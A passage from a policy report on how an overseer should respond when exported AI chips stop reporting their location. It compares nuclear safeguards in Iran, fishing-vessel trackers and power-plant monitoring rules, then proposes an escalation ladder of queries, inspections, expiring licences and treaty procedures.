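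A later count can't fill this gap because nobody outside Iran knows what the total should be. If inspectors found 1,000 new centrifuges, they couldn't tell whether Iran had made 1,000 or 1,500. Exported chips are easier to count because the manufacturer knows how many it made and the serial number of each one. But a later count can't show what the chips did during a gap, just as it can't show how many centrifuges Iran made. An overseer who finds all 1,000 chips in a data centre still won't know what they computed last month unless somebody kept a trustworthy record.

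Inspectors could still visit Iran's enrichment plants and measure the uranium until June 2025. On 12 June, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared nuclear material and activities, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to Rauf. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined the attacks. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

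The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% when the attacks began. The stockpile contained up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities, in a form with a conversion time of one to three weeks. By early September 2025, after less than three months without access, the agency said verification of the stockpile was overdue. By November 2026 the gap had lasted 17 months.

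The IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites in late 2025, but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones. By February 2026, according to Newsday, the agency could give no information about the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. A new war that began on 28 February brought further attacks on nuclear facilities.

On 9 September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, the first such referral of Iran in 20 years. In describing the grounds, ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) emphasises Iran's failure to cooperate with an investigation into old uranium traces, while the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) emphasises its refusal to open the bombed sites. Both say the council is unlikely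 to act because Russia and China can veto any action. The council did impose a series of sanctions after a referral in 2006.

The referral hasn't restored access. In November 2026 Grossi told the board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power plant, according to Dunya News' *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the 2025 attacks. Inspectors had planned to visit it the day the bombing began.

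Iran argues that an immediate inspection would help its enemies plan another attack, and that countries which valued safeguards wouldn't have bombed sites under safeguards. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi sees no technical obstacle to access. This doesn't answer Iran's objection, which is about how others might use the information. The objection is plausible during a war, but accepting it leaves the IAEA unable to verify enough uranium for several bombs. A treaty on AI chips could face the same dispute, because a list of a country's largest data centres would be useful to an attacker. Its members would do better to agree in advance who may see location data and what happens to inspections during a war.

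The agency has not inferred from the refusal that Iran diverted uranium, but it has not cleared Iran either. In a November 2026 report quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, it wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". This is much like a verdict of "none" on a silent chip. The agency still called the lack of information a serious proliferation concern and asked for urgent action. An overseer of chips can likewise treat a long refusal as serious without claiming to know where the chips are.

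If access resumes, inspectors will know what to look for, because the IAEA has good records from just before the attacks. Rauf notes that these include an accurate count of tagged uranium cylinders. The uranium enriched to 60% could fit in 16 or more cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 cm wide. Finding them may mean searching rubble that contains unexploded bombs and toxic chemicals, and some of the uranium may have escaped from its containers. A chip overseer would also benefit from baseline records, which it could get by checking every serial number soon after installation, while the operator is still cooperative.

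### Fishing vessels with broken trackers

European Union rules require many fishing vessels to carry a satellite tracker that reports their position to the authorities. If the tracker fails at sea, the master has to report the position manually. Once the vessel is in port, it normally can't leave until the tracker is repaired.

Under the EU rule, a vessel whose tracker fails can finish its current trip but can't start another until the tracker works again. This gives an owner who wants to keep fishing a strong reason to fix it, and the authorities don't have to prove that anyone tampered with it. The manual reports are weaker evidence than automatic ones because a dishonest master can make up a position, but they commit the master to a specific claim that a patrol ship could contradict.

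An operator with silent chips could similarly send a daily signed statement listing their serial numbers and rack positions. An equivalent of the port is harder to find, because a fishing vessel has to come in to land its catch and refuel, while a chip can run for years without being moved. The overseer would have to use occasions when the operator needs something, such as a new shipment, a repair or a licence renewal.

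### Ships that switch off their transponders

Many ships also carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder, which broadcasts their position to help avoid collisions. Crews can switch it off. *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch, Clavelle, White et al., 2022) presents the first global dataset of deliberate AIS disabling in commercial fisheries.

But ships also disappear from the data when reception is poor. A satellite may miss a transponder in crowded waters, for example, because too many ships are transmitting at once. The researchers therefore looked for long gaps that began far from shore, in areas where satellites normally received signals well. They found more than 55,000 suspected cases of disabling. National Fisherman's *New study reveals where fishing vessels disable identification devices* gives the study period as 2017 to 2019.

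The gaps hid more than 4.9 million hours of vessel activity, or up to 6% of the total, according to the abstract of *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (2022). The average was about 90 hours per case, or nearly four days. Hot spots for disabling included waters near the national fishing zones of Argentina and West African countries.

These figures measure how much activity the crews hid, whether or not it was legal. UC Santa Cruz (2022), where the lead author worked, says that disabling a transponder may be legitimate in some cases, while other cases look like attempts to hide illegal activity. Global Fishing Watch's *Hotspots of Unseen Fishing Vessels Illuminate Areas of Concern* gives the example of crews hiding good fishing spots from competitors. The method can also miss cases, because a disabled transponder is hard to distinguish from a weak signal close to shore or in areas with poor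 reception.

An overseer of chips could use the same method by measuring how reliably reports normally arrive from each site, then prioritizing long gaps at sites where the connection is usually good. Sites with poor connections would get less attention, so the overseer would still need to make some random visits to them.

The study also makes it harder to know what an overseer should conclude from a deliberate outage. A cloud company might block reports because it doesn't want NVIDIA or a rival to learn how busy its chips are. That could still break its licence, but it wouldn't mean that the company had sold the chips. The overseer could remove this excuse by collecting only each chip's identity, firmware and approximate location, and by having a neutral party receive the reports. An operator that kept blocking reports would then need a better explanation.

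### Power-plant monitors and harsher substitute values

Large US power plants continuously measure the pollution from their smokestacks under a federal regulation, 40 CFR Part 75. Under the federal acid rain programme, a plant must surrender an allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide it emits, so missing data could save it money. The regulation prevents this by filling each missing hour with a substitute value, which tends to be higher when the monitor has been less reliable.

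The table gives the bands for sulphur dioxide from eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*. The last two columns show the bands applied to an imaginary plant that measured 100 parts per million (ppm) in the hours just before and after a gap. Over the previous 720 valid hours, its 90th percentile was 140 ppm, its 95th percentile 160 ppm and its maximum 200 ppm. Its maximum potential concentration is 500 ppm.

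| Monitor availability | Substitute value for each missing hour | 6-hour gap | 30-hour gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the hours before and after, for gaps up to 24 hours. For longer gaps, that average or the 90th percentile, whichever is higher | 100 ppm | 140 ppm |
| 90% to below 95% | The same average, for gaps up to 8 hours. For longer gaps, that average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher | 100 ppm | 160 ppm |
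| 80% to below 90% | Maximum of the previous 720 valid hours | 200 ppm | 200 ppm |
| Below 80% | Maximum potential concentration | 500 ppm | 500 ppm |

A plant with a good record gets a neutral estimate of its pollution for a short gap in its data and a somewhat harsh one for a long gap. A plant whose monitor works less than 80% of the time has to report the maximum potential level of pollution. Under these rules, the regulator doesn't have to decide whether a fault was real.

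Once a gap exceeds 24 hours, the higher value applies to the whole gap, so the total jumps sharply. If the imaginary plant has a reliable monitor, a 24-hour gap adds up to 2,400 ppm-hours, while a 25-hour gap adds up to 3,500. The plant therefore has a strong reason to finish a repair within a day.

Plants can avoid substitute values by using a backup monitor. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires the regular and redundant backup systems to have been certified before the gap began. A plant with add-on pollution controls may also use a lower substitute in the bottom two bands if it can show that the controls worked properly during the gap. An overseer of chips could copy both rules by testing an operator's second connection before any outage and reducing the consequences for an operator with independent evidence that its chips had stayed in place.

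Part 75 gives plants a financial reason to keep their monitors running, but it contains no data on how much uptime improved as a result. To measure that, a researcher would have to separate the effect of the substitute values from the effects of better equipment and the regulation's other requirements. Part 75 is therefore a useful example of how to design a rule for missing data, but its text isn't evidence that such a rule would make chips report more reliably.

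A plant in the lenient top band could also hide high emissions by switching off its monitor. Suppose it measures 100 ppm, switches off both its monitor and its pollution controls for 20 hours while it emits 300 ppm, and restores both before the next reading. If nobody notices, the missing hours are recorded as 100 ppm. At 95% availability, a plant that runs all year can have 438 hours without data, so it could do this about 20 times a year and stay in the top band. An outage allowance for chips could be exploited in the same way.

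Substitute values could work for chips when a rule limits a quantity, such as BIS's cap on the processing performance supplied to Chinese companies. Suppose an operator normally supplies 30% of its capacity to such companies and 40 of its chips stop reporting. If the site has been reliable, the overseer could count 12 of the 40 towards the limit. If its availability has fallen below 80%, the overseer could count all 40.

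They don't work for location, because a chip is either at its approved site or it isn't. A band based on a year's availability would also react slowly to theft. If a chip reported perfectly for a year and then disappeared, its availability would stay above 95% for 18 days and above 80% for 73 days. The overseer would need a separate deadline for each period without reports, as Part 75 has for each gap.

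### How the three regimes compare

| | Nuclear safeguards | EU vessel trackers | US power-plant monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | The state must account for its material, and inspectors verify it | The master must supply the missing positions | The plant must accept a substitute value or have approved backup data |
| Time allowed | Depends on how quickly the material could become a weapon | The current trip, with manual reports | 24 hours, 8 hours or none before harsher values apply |
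| Fallback channel | A second seal or camera, then re-measurement | Manual position reports | A certified backup monitor |
| Penalty | Special inspection, then possible referral to the Security Council | The vessel can't leave port | Higher recorded emissions, which use up allowances |

The consequences in the two right-hand columns are almost automatic and mild enough for an honest party to tolerate. The nuclear regime's consequences can be far more serious, but the later steps require a vote. The automatic approach seems better for chips that miss a few reports, because it requires no accusation and gives officials less chance to favour an important customer. Once chips have not reported for weeks, the overseer needs to check the chips themselves, as the nuclear regime requires for the items it monitors.

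The pollution rule is the least suitable guide to a possible chip theft because chips are small and movable. A power plant stays in place while its monitor is down, and its emissions have an upper limit that the regulator can use as a worst case. Enriched uranium is a closer match, since Iran's most worrying stockpile could fit in a few dozen cylinders or fewer. But a stolen chip is useful as soon as somebody installs it, whereas uranium takes time to turn into a weapon.

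Chips are also numerous, though this may be less of an obstacle than it sounds. According to Rauf, the IAEA used to spend more than 1,000 person-days a year on inspections and assessment in Iran alone. If an inspector could check 100 chips a day, 1,000 person-days would cover 100,000 chips once a year. The IAEA put the cost of monitoring under the nuclear deal and a related protocol at €10.4 million a year, which would be €104 per chip for 100,000 chips. Costs would be small compared with the price of the chips if the chips were in a few large data centres, but much higher if they were spread over thousands of sites in dozens of countries.

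Finally, private companies hold most exported chips, whereas the IAEA's agreements are with states. Unlike a state, a shell company can avoid inspection by closing after it sells its chips, leaving nobody to answer questions. But BIS can refuse a company's next licence without asking the Security Council, and NVIDIA can refuse its next order. These powers matter most when the operator has a legitimate business to protect. A treaty body would have much less influence over a state that made its own chips and had a powerful ally to block any penalty.

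## Escalation from a query to an inspection and a penalty

An overseer missing attestations from 40 chips can start with steps that place almost no burden on an honest operator, and move on to a visit or a penalty only if chips are still unaccounted for. Nobody seems to have published a complete escalation ladder for AI chips, but Avellar and Grunewald outline the main steps. They suggest ping-based checks first, video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong, and enforcement if an investigation confirms a violation.

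The table below adds the other steps, with deadlines and ways to object. It assumes chips report daily. We set all the deadlines using the published failure records and the false-alarm calculations, and no overseer has tried them on real chips.

| Step | Trigger | Deadline | How the operator can contest it | Origin of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic retry | A scheduled report doesn't arrive | 12 hours | No need, since nobody has judged the operator yet | NVIDIA's advice to rerun failed checks, extended here to missing reports |
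| 2. Query to the operator | The retries fail and the verifier's own services were working | Reply within 24 hours | Point to a fault in the verifier's log, or to a registry entry that shows the chip in storage | Synthesis, close to BIS's guidance on red flags |
| 3. Proof of cause | The chips are still silent when the reply arrives or falls due | 3 days | Offer other records, or ask a second official to review a rejection | Synthesis, from the game theory of feigned outages |
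| 4. Live video or an alternative channel | The proof is missing, or nobody independent can confirm it | 24 hours | Choose the other method, or ask for a visit instead | Avellar and Grunewald for video, synthesis for the channel |
| 5. Short-notice visit | Chips are still unaccounted for, or a random draw picks a closed case | Within 7 days, with at most 24 hours' notice | Object to an inspector or to the viewing of confidential areas, without delaying the count | CSET and Avellar and Grunewald for the visit, synthesis for the notice |
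| 6. Hold on new shipments | Inspectors can't find the chips, or the operator refuses the visit | Starts at once and lapses after 30 days unless the overseer renews it with written reasons | Appeal to an official who didn't open the case and must decide within 10 days | Synthesis, from exporters' duty to resolve red flags |
| 7. Penalty | Evidence of diversion, a false statement or a continued refusal | 30 days to answer written charges | A hearing before the penalty takes effect | US export law for the penalty, synthesis for the procedure |

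If every step meets its deadline, inspectors arrive within twelve and a half days of the first missed report. A smuggler could move 40 chips to another country sooner than that, so this process can't prevent a first theft, but it can stop the next delivery and start an investigation while shipping records are fresh. AI Frontiers similarly argues that an early signal from location checks lets BIS act faster and choose better targets.

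The overseer doesn't always have to wait for the visit before holding shipments. If 400 more chips are about to leave for the same operator, it should hold them while it investigates, because it can release them later but may never get them back once they ship. The hold should apply to that operator and its owners, not to its whole country. Martin quotes an executive at a US reseller who worries that BIS's recent rules could end up "vilifying an entire region".

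The query also has to reach whoever has the chips now, who may not be the original buyer. CNAS (2025) recommended that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled AI chip. Without these notices, the overseer could spend the first few days finding out who has the chips.

### Where invalid and anomalous reports join the ladder

A bad report from a chip is already some evidence of a problem, so the overseer should often start above the first step of escalation. Expired certificates and unknown firmware justify a query, which the overseer should send to the manufacturer as well as the operator, because either problem may have an innocent explanation that only the manufacturer can confirm.

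A fast reply to a landmark in the wrong country is more serious, because the chip is near that landmark unless someone has copied its key or the landmark's recorded position is wrong. The overseer should check the landmark the same day, then hold shipments and go straight to a visit. It should do the same if one chip identity answers from two distant places.

A tip from an employee can also justify an inspection, even if every chip is reporting. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting sanctions. At the same rates and the illustrative penalty of $270,000 per chip, a technician who revealed the diversion of 40 chips would receive $1.1–3.2 million. That might persuade someone who helped to stage an inspection to report the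 deception.

### The 40 silent chips on the ladder

Suppose the 40 chips in the opening example last reported at 09:00 on Monday. When no report arrives at 09:00 on Tuesday, the verifier retries until 21:00, with a fresh nonce each time. Chips in other data centres are reporting normally, so a general fault in the verifier is unlikely. The overseer opens one case for all 40 chips and sends the operator a query.

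On Wednesday the operator replies that a network switch has failed, and it sends the switch's log. It replaces the switch on Thursday, and 32 chips start sending valid reports again. The overseer closes the case for those 32, though it keeps the gap on their record. The eight chips in the fifth server still send no reports. The operator says it has sent that server back to the manufacturer for repair.

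If that is true, the manufacturer can confirm the eight serial numbers. The overseer then changes the registry entry to "in repair" and sets a date to ask again. The operator has only had to send a few emails and has lost no computing time.

Suppose the manufacturer has no record of the server. The deadline for proof passes on Saturday evening, and the operator changes its story to say the server is in a storeroom. On Sunday a technician uses a live video call to show a server with the right labels on its case. The overseer asks for a signed report from the chips, but the technician says the server won't start. That could be true, so the overseer still has no proof of a violation. But the operator has given two conflicting explanations and nobody has identified the eight chips, which is enough to justify a visit.

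If the inspectors find the eight chips, even if they are broken, the operator may get only a warning for its inaccurate first answer. If they find a replica, BIS holds the operator's next order and starts a penalty case.

### Whether inspections are worth their cost

The main evidence on the cost of inspecting AI chips comes from a model by CSET researchers. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated, for each one, the cost of ping-based checks and physical inspections and how many diverted chips each method was expected to detect. Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections didn't detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario.

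That result is plausible because most of the cost of a ping-based system doesn't depend on how many chips it covers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an estimate that the necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million to roll out, or under $10 per chip for a fleet of 100,000. The landmark servers and the staff to run them would cost more, but one landmark can check many chips repeatedly, while inspectors have to travel to each site every time.

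However, a result that holds in every scenario has been shown only for the assumptions the researchers varied and the ranges they tested. Physical inspections would look better if smugglers found a cheap way to fake ping replies, or if most chips were in a few huge halls where one visit could cover tens of thousands of them. CSET's measure also counts only detected chips, so it leaves out smuggling that the prospect of a visit deters. Feldgoise says nobody can know exactly how much smuggling location checks would deter.

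The simulation compares two ways of searching for diverted chips, whereas the ladder uses visits mainly to settle cases that other checks have already narrowed down. Narrowing them down first greatly reduces the cost of finding a diverted chip. Suppose it costs $100 to inspect one chip, and inspectors always recognise a replica. In the earlier worked example, only 0.2% of the chips in the registry were diverted, so random inspections would cost about $50,000 per diverted chip found. Of the chips still unexplained after the request for proof, 75% were diverted, so inspecting those would cost about $133 per find.

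CSET and IAPS disagree about video inspections. CSET judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only ping-based checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. Video inspections, mailed-in chips and inventory software did not meet the security criterion. Avellar and Grunewald of IAPS include video because it needs fewer resources than a visit, but they warn that an operator could stage it or use AI to fake the feed.

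Both views fit the ladder if a bad video moves the case up a step and a good one doesn't close it permanently. Some cases closed after a convincing video should still go into the random draw for visits.

The alternative channel gives stronger evidence than video. A technician could connect a silent server to a laptop with a mobile internet connection, pass on a fresh nonce from the verifier and return the chips' signed reports. This would confirm which chips answered, but perhaps not where they were. If the mobile connection took 25 milliseconds one way, the fibre formula would show only that the chips were within 5,000 km of the landmark. The overseer would therefore want both a signed report and a video of the same server, and would still have to trust that the two matched.

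### Notice and chip identities during a visit

If proved, the use of relabelled replicas in the Super Micro case would show how an inspection can fail even when inspectors reach the right building. Short notice would have only partly helped. An operator with two weeks' warning could order replicas, borrow working servers or coach its staff, while an operator with one day would have to use what it already had. But one person could probably relabel five servers in an hour, so an operator that kept replicas nearby would be ready for almost any visit. Inspectors must therefore identify the chips, not just read the labels, however little notice they give.

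In a sound procedure, the inspector would bring a laptop, connect it to the server and send each chip a nonce that nobody at the site has seen. A genuine chip can sign the nonce even if the building's internet connection has failed, but a replica can't sign it on its own because it has no key.

A more sophisticated replica could forward the nonce to the real chip in another country and return that chip's signature. The inspector should therefore unplug the server from every other network before the test, and time the reply in case the replica contains a hidden radio link. If the real chip were 2,500 km away, a round trip through fibre would take at least 25 milliseconds. The test should use the chip's normal response to ping-based checks, because slow signing could hide a delay of that size.

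A smuggler who had extracted a chip's key could put it in the replica, which would then pass. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying GPUs by small physical differences in their hardware instead of by a stored key. Its proof of concept re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. This is direct evidence from GPUs, but an overseer would need a much larger trial, because even at 99.9% accuracy, checking each chip in a fleet of 100,000 once would misidentify about 100. The overseer would also have to record each chip's fingerprint before any dispute, ideally at the factory.

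Broken chips need another method, because some of them can't sign or produce a fingerprint. Inspectors could seal such a chip in a bag and send it to the manufacturer, which should be able to tell a real chip from a shell. An honest operator loses little, since the chip wasn't working anyway.

### BIS's capacity and private auditors

BIS doesn't seem to publish how many of its overseas end-use checks (visits to confirm that exported goods are where they should be and in permitted use) involve AI chips, or how many staff are available for them. The clearest recent figure is the $450 million that, according to Avellar and Grunewald, the Trump administration requested for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year. They say that even this would not fully close the agency's resource gap, and that its technology is outdated. The money would have to cover everything BIS does, so the figure doesn't show how many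 data centres the agency could visit.

It is easier to estimate how many visits the ladder would require. In the worked example, about 50 honest chips a month in a fleet of 100,000 were still unexplained after the request for proof. If they went silent in groups of eight, there would be about six visits a month, or 75 a year. If each visit took two inspectors three days, including travel, the total would be 450 person-days a year, or about two full-time inspectors. A fleet of a million chips would need about 20 inspectors. Real diversions and random visits would add to this workload, while successful video checks would reduce it.

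These numbers are illustrative, but BIS could probably manage targeted visits if the earlier steps work. If BIS visited every site with a silent chip without first requesting proof, compliant chips alone would trigger about 125 visits a month for a fleet of 100,000.

The lower steps need staff too, because someone has to read the operators' replies. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, observes that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. That would suit the ladder poorly, because it relies on quick answers to settle most cases without a visit. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* also reports that penalties have risen while government training and outreach have slowed. Higher fines may deter smugglers, but honest operators would still need help working out which logs to send.

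Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit independent auditors to carry out checks, and a separate IAPS report develops the idea in detail. Auditors based in Malaysia or Brazil could reach a local data centre within a day, which a small team from Washington could rarely do. But an auditor paid by the data centre's operator has a reason to please that operator.

BIS could reduce that problem by assigning the auditors itself and funding them from a fee on all licence holders. It could also repeat a random sample of their visits and withdraw accreditation from any auditor that missed an obvious replica. Auditors should report what they find and leave the decision on a hold or penalty to BIS, so that one private company doesn't decide whether another can buy chips.

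NVIDIA's own visits to customer sites are also useful, since the company knows what its servers should look like inside. But they need the same spot checks, because NVIDIA has a commercial conflict of interest too.

### Penalties that the chip enforces

In the ladder, a person decides on every serious consequence, but some proposals would build the consequence into the chip. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *conditional export controls on ai chips* lists several options, including offline licensing, which could enforce limits on where a chip is or who uses it. It also suggests restricting the bandwidth between chips, so that a buyer can't combine them for unauthorised training of large models.

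An expiring licence could work as follows:

1. An issuer, such as the manufacturer or a regulator, signs a licence that names one chip and allows it to run for 90 days.
2. The chip checks the signature and counts down the time.
3. The chip sends an attestation before the licence expires. If the attestation and location check pass, the issuer signs another licence.
4. If no new licence arrives, the chip slows down or stops.

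The operator can carry the licence to the chip as a file, so the chip doesn't need a constant connection. If a chip with an expiring licence sends no attestations, it eventually stops even if nobody investigates, whereas under the ladder it keeps running while people investigate.

The strongest argument for this approach is that it makes a stolen chip much less valuable. At the $2 an hour used earlier, a chip could earn at most $4,320 in rent in 90 days. If that replaced the $30,000 gain in the deterrence example, the chance of detection needed to deter diversion would fall from 10% to about 1.6%. The licence would also work against front companies that close before anyone can fine them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from the manufacturer TSMC.

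This penalty works only if the smuggler can't tamper with the chip's clock, extract its key or obtain licences by faking its location. A smuggler with the chip in a workshop has plenty of time to try. The penalty is therefore least reliable against the well-funded smugglers an overseer most wants to stop.

False alarms are the main harm to honest operators. In the earlier example of repeated misses, 100 chips in a fleet of 100,000 were silent on a typical day and half of them recovered by the next, so about 50 more went silent each day. If each valid report renewed the licence, a one-day licence would expire on about 1,500 honest chips a month, and a seven-day licence on about 23. Some of those chips would already be broken and lose nothing, but others would be doing useful work behind a failed network connection.

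Longer licences would nearly eliminate these false alarms in the example, but real repairs can last for months and wouldn't follow such a neat pattern. Longer licences also wouldn't remove the risk of a failure that affects every chip at once. If the issuer's servers were down for longer than the licences lasted, the whole fleet would stop, and a fleet of 100,000 chips would lose about $4.8 million a day in rent. An attacker could try to cause such an outage, and anyone who stole the issuer's signing key could license smuggled chips.

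Slowing a chip down is milder than stopping it. A chip at half speed would cost its operator about $24 a day, and an honest operator could finish urgent work while fixing the fault. A smuggler would also keep half the chip's value, so slowing a chip suits cases where the overseer is still unsure.

Foreign customers may object even if the mechanism never fails. A data centre that must renew a US licence every 90 days depends on the goodwill of every future US administration. NVIDIA says its GPUs have no kill switches or backdoors, and CSIS asks whether on-chip controls can replace enforcement while keeping foreign trust. A hospital or bank in a friendly country would have good reason to ask the same question before buying the chips.

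The Chip Security Act wouldn't require these penalties. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the bill prohibits them, but the clause it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring them. A manufacturer could presumably still offer an expiring licence, and a customer could accept one.

Baker and colleagues suggest that verification tools that can also enforce rules should require several parties to approve any enforcement action. With an expiring licence, the chip should therefore accept a renewal from any one of, say, three bodies, so that it shuts down only if none of them renews. If all three had to sign each renewal, any one of them could shut down a data centre by not signing. The drawback of accepting any one renewal is that a single lenient or corrupt issuer could keep a smuggled chip running.

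For current exports, it seems better to have people decide penalties. This is slower, but an operator can contest a penalty before it loses anything, and a mistake affects one case rather than a whole fleet. Expiring licences may be worth testing with high-risk buyers who accept them in return for faster approval. The licences should last for months, and an independent body should be able to renew them during an appeal.

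### Escalation under a treaty

BIS can make consent to visits a condition of an export licence, but a treaty body has to get that consent from governments, including ones that make their own chips and don't need a licence. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues classed data-centre inspections as "access-dependent" because they need the approval of the state under suspicion. They noted that states might object on privacy and sovereignty grounds. They left later researchers to work out who should hold which powers and how to make a response proportionate to a violation.

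Most of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include challenge inspections, but much depends on who can order one. If a majority of members must approve each visit, a suspect state with enough allies can block it. Letting any member order a visit alone avoids this problem, but a rival could then use visits to harass a competitor or learn about its data centres.

A reasonable compromise would let the treaty's technical staff carry out the first four steps and let the chief inspector order a visit. Members could stop the visit only by a large majority and within a short, fixed time. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for challenge inspections, which any member can request. Its Executive Council has 12 hours to stop one and needs a three-quarters majority. The same reasoning applies to chips, because delay helps anyone who needs to move or replace them.

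During a visit, a state should be able to refuse access to model weights, customer data and code, which inspectors don't need to count and identify chips. Baker and colleagues treat the protection of such information as a condition for any workable agreement. Unlike a nuclear plant, chips can be moved, so if a hall is too sensitive to enter, the operator could bring the 40 chips to a neutral room, where inspectors could test their identities. This would prove that the operator still had the chips, though not that they had been in the hall all month.

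The state should face a consequence if it refuses the count itself. Baker and colleagues mention the option of treating such a refusal as a procedural violation. This would let the treaty body move to the seventh step of the ladder without first proving diversion.

Disputes would be easier to settle if the treaty separated decisions about facts from decisions about penalties. A panel of engineers could decide whether the verifier was working, whether a signature was valid and whether the chips shown to inspectors were the registered ones. It could decide within days if members had agreed on the panel in advance. The members' governments would then decide on the penalty, which is a political choice. A state that lost on the facts could still argue that the proposed penalty was too harsh, but it couldn't use that argument to reopen the question of whether the chips were missing.

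Forty chips would probably be too few to justify these steps. Baker and colleagues designed their proposals for uses involving thousands of chips over several months, so a treaty body should handle small gaps by query and video and keep visits for larger or repeated ones. For larger gaps, it would also have evidence that doesn't depend on access to the chips whose attestations are missing. Baker and colleagues describe power sensors, devices that monitor data passing between chips, interviews with staff, whistleblowers and national intelligence. The sensors and monitoring devices need more development, and a state that refuses inspectors might also remove them. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but they depend on people being able to speak safely.

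If the state still refuses, the members can cut off new chips, spare parts and servicing until it allows the count. This is the sixth step of the ladder, applied to a state. It would put real pressure on a state that imports its chips, but one that makes its own could wait. The other members would then have to decide whether to keep the limits they had accepted.
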